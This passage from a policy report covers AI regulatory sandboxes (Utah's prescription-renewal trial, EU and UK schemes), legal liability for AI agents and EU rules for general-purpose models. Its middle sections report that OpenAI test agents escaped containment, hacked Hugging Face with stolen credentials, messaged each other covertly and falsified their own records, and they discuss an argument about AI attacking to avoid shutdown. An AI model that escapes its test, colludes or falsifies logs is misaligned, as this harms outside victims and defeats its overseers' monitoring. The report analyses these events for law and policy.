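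The early stages are also too small to detect rare harms. If none of 250 patients suffers a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 250, or about 1 in 80, by a standard statistical rule of thumb for 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without a serious incident, it could still be as high as about 1 in 400. Either rate would be alarming for routine renewals.

A doctor reviewed every recommendation in these results. The results are encouraging for an AI supervised by a doctor, which Utah could have tested without such a broad waiver, but they do not yet show what happens when the doctor's approval is no longer required.

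### Objections from doctors

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. It asked the state to suspend the trial, arguing that a renewal is a clinical decision in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose or look for side effects and new drug interactions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The state refused to end the trial and pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every case, though the agreement provides for a later stage in which they will not.

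The complaint about consultation is hard to answer. In its proposal, Doctronic presented the trial as a chance for the state medical board to learn and develop suitable policies, but that is difficult if the board hears about the trial only afterwards.

The medical objection is less clear-cut. The pharmacy magazine Drug Topics (2026) reported the criticism that Doctronic's system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. But Doctronic argues in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. The fair comparison is therefore with a doctor approving a request on a screen, who may not have a recent reading either but may have the patient's medical history. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to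 such records, and compared their advantages with the information that prescribers across the country usually have.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's summary of her commentary. The agreement preserves the right to sue, but to bring a claim a patient also needs a defendant and a standard of care. Doctronic has partly addressed this with malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an approved system without facing the same scrutiny again.

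Utah has since expanded the programme, announcing three more health trials and agreements with two large health systems on 5 October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that one system will draft physiotherapy exercises and another will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic's does. The third, from Nolla Health, will go beyond renewing doctors' prescriptions and prescribe certain acne medicines itself. The state is also bringing in outside evaluators and more medical expertise, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). These additions should produce better evidence than a company's reports on its own product, although they would have been more useful before the first trial began.

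### The SANDBOX Act and waivers elsewhere

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers request waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The bill had not become law by early 2026. A federal waiver could in principle settle whether a company may use AI to prescribe under federal drug rules, which Utah cannot settle itself.

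Supporters of long waivers can argue that few investors will fund a product that may become illegal in a year. But a ten-year waiver would last longer than the time since OpenAI released GPT-3, and Collingridge's dilemma would make it hard to end. Utah's limit of 12 months plus one extension means officials must review the evidence while they can still easily end the waiver.

European governments are becoming more open to waivers too. On 4 December 2026 they agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, which may temporarily exempt a company from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The principles are a non-binding recommendation. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) had described the Commission's proposal for them as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the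 bottom up. On this view, trials would show which rules are unnecessary, and legislators could then remove them for everyone.

### Evidence from British finance

AI sandboxes are too new for anyone to have measured their effects properly, so the best evidence comes from finance. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, studied companies that entered the British sandbox. After entry, they raised about 15% more capital than companies that did not enter, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

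The Financial Conduct Authority chose companies with promising ideas, and investors might have backed the same companies anyway. To account for this selection, the economists compared companies in the sandbox with similar ones that never joined, and early entrants with companies that the authority admitted later. The second comparison is more convincing because the authority considered both groups good enough to admit. It is still imperfect, since companies that applied early may have been better organised or closer to launching a product.

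The result is good evidence that a sandbox helps its participants raise money, which the economists attribute to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about the companies. The result is weaker evidence of a benefit to the economy, because some of the money might otherwise have gone to competitors outside the sandbox. The study also did not measure whether customers benefited, which is what a patient in Utah would most want to know.

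There is less reason to expect the same effect from the EU's AI sandboxes. A financial company in the British sandbox dealt with the regulator that would decide whether it could operate, whereas an AI company in the EU may deal with one authority in the sandbox and another body at the conformity assessment. Marcelin also cites a World Bank report that found financial sandboxes had benefits for regulators, companies and consumers, but warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh them.

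### Capture, consent and competition

Officials who spend months helping a company may start to want its product to succeed. Critics call this regulatory capture, and the risk is greater in an office like Utah's, which has to both encourage innovation and protect the public. Disclosure is a partial remedy, and Utah has published the Doctronic agreement, its own progress report and the medical board's letter. The EU discloses less about individual trials, because an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. But national authorities must publish annual reports or summaries that cover incidents and lessons.

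Another criticism is that ordinary people bear the risks of the experiment. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and get their consent, but patients are less free to refuse when the alternative is a long wait. Doctronic says that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. This shortage is also the best argument for the trial, since patients who run out of heart medication while waiting for an appointment can be harmed too. A proper evaluation would count those cases as well as the AI's mistakes, but Utah has left most measurements of benefit to the later stages.

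Governments may also compete to offer the least demanding sandbox. Marcelin warns that AI companies could deliberately choose the laxer sandboxes in Europe. The new regulation sets common selection criteria and standard templates to prevent this, but it cannot equalize authorities' budgets or their willingness to stop a trial. American states have no common rules of this kind, so a company that disliked Utah's conditions could try another state. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have their own sandboxes, and in January 2026 Doctronic's founders were already talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri.

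Sandboxes also have few places. Spain's had room for 12 systems, while the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to far more. If the British results are a guide, a place is worth money, so officials who allocate places help some companies beat others. Giving small companies priority makes this fairer but does not create more places. Publishing the lessons, as Spain did, is a better answer because it helps companies that were never admitted.

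### Can a general-purpose model enter a sandbox?

The AI Act's sandboxes are for AI systems, not the models inside them. The 2026 amendment allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. These include products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, so a general-purpose product can legally enter a sandbox if the AI Office opens one.

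The plan would be harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot. Doctronic and Utah could agree on a list of about 190 drugs and three renewal periods, but a chatbot company and the authority could only choose a sample of uses, and they would learn little about the rest from the trial.

Doctronic's system had already handled more than 14 million conversations about people's health before the company's agreement with Utah, but the agreement covers only prescription renewals and gives no regulatory relief for anything else on its website. Limiting the trial to one task makes it manageable, and doctors provide a standard for comparison. But success would not show that the same technology can safely diagnose chest pain, and every new task would need its own trial. A regulator with room for 12 systems could not test every use of a model that thousands of companies adapt for different purposes.

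An AI system may also change after it has been checked. Doctronic's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly updating its guidelines, so by its thousandth patient the system may differ from the one that doctors checked on the first 250. Britain has the same problem with software updates for self-driving cars. A sandbox plan could require new tests after any major change, but someone would have to decide which changes are major, and even a small change to a general-purpose model can affect tasks that nobody was trying to alter.

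A regulator could instead supervise the release of a whole model to a small group of users, much as Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. This would reveal common faults before millions of people encountered them. It would reveal much less about deliberate misuse, because the company would choose trustworthy organisations for the trial and criminals would get access only after the wider release. Such a trial also works only while the company keeps control of the model, because no authority can recall a model that people have downloaded. Utah, by contrast, can end the Doctronic trial at any time by withdrawing its permission.

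## Responsibility for AI agents after the Hugging Face intrusion

Companies also test AI without a regulator's supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when the AI agents in the test escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. Nobody can prosecute or sue an AI agent, so courts must decide whether a company or person behind it is responsible, and the answer depends on which branch of law they apply.

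### The intrusion and the response

The test gave the agents software weaknesses to exploit and scored the results. OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they found a way out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then entered Hugging Face's internal systems, partly with stolen credentials.

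Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and told law enforcement before it knew whose agents they were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company counted more than 17,000 recorded actions but found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents reached only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test, according to the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

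OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. It deactivated the unreleased research model involved and let outside researchers study the incident. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment on 26 August. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises the findings. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. Some had falsified records of their own actions. OpenAI first reported that the agents were seeking the test's solutions, but METR found that they were mainly trying to work out how the scoring system operated.

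The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), reports that Anthropic found its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed.

Politicians of both parties responded. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation and said it was "reckless" of OpenAI to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour (Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under consumer protection law (Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California sued OpenAI in November, and members of Congress cited the intrusion in support of two bills.

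### Hacking law and intent

American prosecutors would turn first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The agents clearly had no authorisation, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Prosecutors would not need to prove malice, since a hacker who breaks in out of curiosity is also guilty, but they would probably need to prove that someone intended to break in.

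Cohen and colleagues see a possible way around this problem. One provision of the Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that it could be reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. But the access itself must still be intentional, so prosecutors would have to persuade a court that setting up the test amounted to intending the break-in.

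Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI with a crime, and how the case differed from the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988 as an experiment, and it spread out of control and disabled computers across the United States. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged the damage, whereas OpenAI designed its test to contain the agents. The comparison would be much stronger if investigators found that OpenAI's staff knew the agents were attacking an outsider and let them continue. METR did not determine when the company became aware of the agents' unauthorised behaviour.

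Ryan Calo, who co-directs the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed, but he thinks it should now be easier to prove that a company could have anticipated such an incident. In June 2026, a month before the intrusion, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking, but the order does not change what prosecutors must prove.

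British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access. It asks whether Parliament should make it a crime to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. A recklessness offence would be easier to justify than a negligence offence, because the threat of prison for an ordinary mistake might discourage companies from running the hacking tests they use to learn what their models can do.

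### Negligence and California's AB 316

A negligence claim does not require intent. Under the usual test, as described in an analysis for the California Legislature, the victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. A developer or user of AI can therefore be liable if it supervises or deploys the system without reasonable care.

Hugging Face could point out that OpenAI chose to turn off safeguards on models it knew were good at hacking. METR noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, two months before the attack. OpenAI could reply that it had isolated the test and that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. But finding unknown flaws was one of the skills that made these models worth testing, which weakens that reply. The outcome would probably depend on what OpenAI's staff had noticed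 by early July and what they did about it.

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", in the wording reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The governor signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI could not defend against a California claim by saying that the agents had acted on their own. According to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the law's sponsor wanted to ensure accountability for harms such as chatbots encouraging children to hurt themselves.

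Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* notes that AB 316 is narrow. The law does not create a new duty or remove the need to prove carelessness, and it does not affect criminal cases. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly to blame. OpenAI could not defend itself by blaming its agents, but it could use many of the same facts to argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to carry out the intrusion. AB 316 will make the most difference where the harm was predictable and the company's only excuse is that no employee chose it.

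Even a careless company might not have to pay for all the harm it causes. Hugging Face's known losses are mainly the cost of investigating the intrusion and rebuilding its systems, and courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts award damages for such losses when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. In those cases, he would also let victims reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness, so they would not have to find the mistake in a developer's private records. Both changes would help Hugging Face, because a person who did what the agents did would be a criminal.

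Other scholars would make companies liable even when they had been careful. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for treating advanced AI like blasting with explosives, for which courts impose strict liability. Strict liability would give developers a strong reason to avoid dangerous tests or insure against the harm they cause. The analogy fits a hacking test much better than a model drafting emails, so a sensible version might apply only to particular uses of powerful models.

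The person who uses an agent may be a defendant too. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Pearson (2026) proposes shielding end users from negligence claims because AI models are too complex and unpredictable for them. This seems fair for someone who made an ordinary request, but would be harder to defend for a user who ignored warnings or gave an agent access to other people's accounts.

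### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for creating a "public nuisance", which means harming a community or a considerable number of people. The state can bring these claims, which are not based on negligence, without showing how much money Hugging Face lost. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

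According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of withholding details (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

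California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. More importantly, the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a court to order changes to how the company tests its models. With such an order, a judge would in effect be regulating one company's testing, while California's legislators have so far mostly required disclosure.

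### Product liability

Product liability lets a victim claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, and companies can be liable for defects that arise from updates or from a system's continued learning. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, as long as the victim shows that this is likely.

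If an agent managing a family's heating switched it off in January and the pipes burst, the family could claim for the flood damage without identifying the fault in the model. Britain's insurance rule for self-driving cars goes further, since an injured cyclist does not need to prove that there was a defect.

The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, even if it had applied in July. OpenAI had never put the research model on the market. The Directive also allows only individuals to claim and excludes damage to data used for professional purposes, so it will do little for most businesses that an agent hacks, defames or overcharges.

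In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more of these cases. It concerned claims based on fault, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the other new rules were enough. Those rules cover damage such as a flooded house, but a business harmed by an agent must now rely on the ordinary negligence rules of whichever member state's law applies.

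### AI agents and the law of agency

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. Under it, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. This rule would favour Hugging Face, because the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had set. OpenAI would argue that hacking an outside company was outside the scope of their work.

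AI agents are not agents in this legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. A court could extend the rules to AI agents by analogy, and the law firm Baker McKenzie thinks agency principles point towards holding the humans and companies behind an agent responsible. But an employer's liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and many wrongs require a state of mind. A court would have to decide whether software can have one, or ignore the question.

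In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law more to diagnose problems than to assign blame. An agent usually knows more than its principal about what it is doing, has discretion over how to do it and may not be loyal. Principals have traditionally dealt with this by paying for good work, monitoring the agent and threatening dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot easily interpret. He therefore calls for new technical and legal ways to make AI agents visible and hold people liable for them.

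The intrusion supports his diagnosis, since no supervisor could have followed 700 agents in real time. It also shows how difficult his remedy will be, because visibility depends on reliable records and some of OpenAI's agents had falsified theirs.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

Contract law settled part of this problem a generation ago. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, a definition Baker McKenzie considers broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent made it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, also allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about it.

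These laws do not fully explain when an action is attributable to someone, but the rules on authority help by analogy. Actual authority comes from what the principal told the agent to do. Apparent authority comes from what the principal led the other party to believe, so it can exist even when the agent disobeys. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

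Suppose Maria asks a shopping agent to buy a black office chair for less than $200. She has given it her card details and access to her account at an online shop. The agent buys a $900 leather armchair that the shop will not take back.

The contract probably binds Maria. She never authorised a $900 purchase, but the shop saw an ordinary order from her account and had no way of knowing her limit. If the agent had ordered 400 armchairs for a small flat, she could argue that the shop must have realised there was a mistake. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people cancel some errors they make when dealing with a shop's automated system, but that rule probably wouldn't help Maria because her agent made the error. The rule also doesn't apply if the shop offered a chance to correct the order before payment.

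If Maria lived in the EU, she could normally return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and might pay only the postage. That right would help her more than any theory of AI agency. In the United States, she would depend on the shop's return policy or a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

That claim would start with the company's terms of service, which probably limit what it must pay. In California, AB 316 would prevent the company from arguing that the agent chose the armchair on its own. The company could still argue that Maria's instructions were unclear or that she ignored an option to approve purchases. The argument about unclear instructions might succeed if she had written "a really good chair, around $200". A spending limit that the software enforces would prevent the dispute and cost much less than a lawsuit.

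The shop may also object to the agent using its site. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser that shopped through customers' accounts. A district court found that the marketplace would probably win under hacking laws, and did not accept that the customers' permission to use the site automatically extended to the agent. The court's order against the agent is on hold during an appeal. If the marketplace wins, Maria's agent could make a valid purchase for her on a site it had no right to enter.

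### Intentions, duties and personhood

Some scholars want to change how the law treats AI agents themselves. Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that the law can attribute an intention to an AI system without making it a legal person. Courts already do something similar when they infer people's intentions from their conduct and attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. A court could find that the agents entered Hugging Face intentionally, because they worked for days to do it, and then consider whether OpenAI should be held responsible.

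Attributing an AI agent's intention to a company would close the gap in hacking law, but the company could then be guilty of a crime because of an intention that none of its staff had. American law already accepts something similar when an employee commits a crime for a company's benefit, but in that case the company can punish the employee who chose to commit it. Attributed intention is easier to accept in a civil case, where the result is compensation.

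Cullen O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose placing legal duties on AI agents themselves in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry that agents perfectly loyal to their users would commit crimes on request. Such an agent would not fear prison, and an owner who was hard to trace might not fear it either. O'Keefe and colleagues think that advanced agents can understand legal rules well enough to follow them, and that the law can give agents duties without giving them rights. Governments would enforce these duties through people, for instance by requiring developers to show, before an agent is used in a sensitive job, that it refuses to break the law.

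Legal rules are often vague, and an agent that refuses too readily could stop its user from doing something lawful. There is also no proven way to train an agent to obey the law in every situation. But the proposal fits the intrusion well. OpenAI needed its agents to attack only the targets in its test, which was lawful because OpenAI had set them up for that purpose. A law-following agent could have completed the test and left Hugging Face alone.

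Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more confident in existing tools. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue that the ordinary connections between programs can restrain agents, because a website or bank can control what outside software does. They also argue that people are responsible for what agents do, and that agents should not become legal persons, however human they seem. The intrusion weakens the first argument, since the agents got past this kind of technical control. It does not affect the second, because Hugging Face would gain nothing from being able to sue an agent that has no money.

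An agent could own money if the law allowed it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a form of "electronic personality" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. If an agent could be held responsible, a company could give it $10,000, let it cause $10 million of damage and tell the victims to sue the agent. Compulsory insurance would give victims a fund to claim from while keeping the company liable.

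Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different and more serious case for limited rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Their concern is future AI systems with goals of their own and considerable power. If people can switch off such a system or take whatever it produces, it has a reason to attack first, and people who realise this have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let the two sides trade. Each would then lose future gains from trade by attacking, which could make peace the better choice.

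The argument assumes that AI systems have stable goals and believe courts will protect them even when people would prefer otherwise, but it does not require AI to be conscious or deserve rights. Property would give a hostile system resources, and a system that expected to win a conflict outright would have less reason to trade. The proposal is for AI considerably more independent than the agents in OpenAI's test, and it would do nothing for present victims, who are better served by a solvent company they can sue.

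### Two bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026)). The announcement cited the intrusion, but the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public (Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026)).

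The bill would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. As computing becomes cheaper, a system would need more of it to reach the $100 million threshold, unless officials changed that figure. Companies would have to report serious incidents and be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down.

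The U.S. House of Representatives text would let the Department of Homeland Security order a proportionate response to such an incident, up to a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The request would fail if officials did not reply within five days, though the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Emergency powers are meant to allow fast action, but a mistaken shutdown could disrupt hospitals and banks that rely on the model before a judge had looked at the evidence.

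The bill would probably have changed little in July. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in a test. The government could argue that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test, but the bill might still not have covered the research model, because it was internal and OpenAI did not offer it to customers. OpenAI could already switch the model off, and later did, but it lacked a way to notice and stop the attack in time. A better version of the bill would include any test that affects an outsider.

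The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on detecting AI agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 9 September 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, to publish guidance within a year. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) says the guidance would explain how organisations can list every agent on their systems, verify who built and operates it, monitor what it does and withdraw its access. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to apply them when buying and using agents.

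Gottheimer says the aim is to know "exactly who's behind" each agent. Hugging Face did not know this for several days, but an identification scheme might not have helped, because an agent that enters with stolen credentials is unlikely to present its own. The standards could have been more useful inside OpenAI, if the company had adopted them. They would cover tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), and such logs could have exposed agents that were falsifying their records.

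The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell security or internet infrastructure and could profit from demand for agent identification. The standards could still be useful, since most companies would benefit from knowing which agents their employees and suppliers have installed. Courts could also treat compliance with the standards as evidence of reasonable care, which would give companies a reason to follow them even where they are voluntary.

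### Which country's law applies

The intrusion mostly involved the United States, but many future incidents will span several countries. For example, a user in Brazil could ask an agent to collect medical supply prices. The agent, developed by a Californian company and running on servers in Ireland, could then damage a hospital's database in Germany.

If the hospital sued in the EU, the court would usually start with the Rome II Regulation, which generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs. That would be German law, and the location of the server would make little difference. A Californian court would compare the interests of the places involved and might choose either Californian or German law. AB 316 would help the hospital only if the court chose Californian law. The user's contract with the developer probably specifies a governing law too, but it does not bind the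 hospital, which never agreed to it.

Even after the applicable law is chosen, a court may be unable to hear the case or enforce its decision. If the developer had no assets in Germany, the hospital might have to ask a California court to enforce a German judgment. The new Product Liability Directive reduces this difficulty for individuals, who can often claim against an importer or representative inside the EU when the manufacturer is elsewhere. The hospital could not do this because it is an organisation.

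The place of damage can be uncertain. If the agent corrupted a database that the hospital kept in three countries, lawyers could argue whether the damage occurred where the servers were or where doctors could no longer read the records. Law-following agents would similarly need to determine which country's law applied before they acted, because collecting certain data might be legal in Brazil and illegal in Germany. A developer could tell its agents to follow the strictest law that might apply, but then one country's restrictions would limit users everywhere.

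Several countries can claim the right to prosecute the same hack. The American hacking law covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce, and the British one can apply if either the defendant or the target computer was in Britain. But extradition requires a human suspect, and the act must usually be a crime in both countries. If both countries' laws require intent, an intrusion that nobody intended may not be a crime in either.

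California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Australia could raise this with a friendly government, and OpenAI has good commercial reasons to cooperate. Schneier predicted an international crisis if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company. An American victim could still sue, but it would struggle to obtain evidence or collect damages if the developer kept its staff and assets in China.

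## The EU's rules for general-purpose models built abroad

A German hospital may struggle to collect damages from a developer in California or China. The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this difficulty by regulating general-purpose models before they cause harm and by making access to the European market depend on compliance. It applies to any company that supplies a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Most frontier models come from the United States or China, so most of the duties fall on foreign companies.

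### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which leaves much room for argument. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that add a rough test. A model generally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video. A model that only plays chess does not count, however much computing its training took.

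Providers have four duties. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and a copyright policy. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. A start-up building a maths tutor on an American model could use the information provided under the second duty to find out what the model does badly. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

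### Models with systemic risk

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists the Commission's examples, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it considers the model just as capable. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way.

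The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and tampering. These rules cover more kinds of harm than the American state bills. CSIS found that the bills define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, such as 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts violations of people's rights and disruption to infrastructure.

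### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, details how companies can meet the Act's broad duties, such as the duty to "assess and reduce systemic risks." It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and one that refuses must do so in some other way.

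The safety chapter requires a company to write down in advance which levels of risk it will accept, test its models against them and explain the results to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. It also sets deadlines for first reports of incidents, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral all signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

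The Code's main weakness is that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and largely report on themselves. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), researchers and campaign groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about computing use and test results.

### The AI Office's powers

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could discuss compliance with companies but could not enforce the rules. It still prefers discussion, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but it can now demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the company to withdraw or recall it.

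The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials who are testing a model demand as much access as the developer's own staff have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Officials can also make the company switch off logs that would show what they were testing. The Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before issuing a fine. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach.

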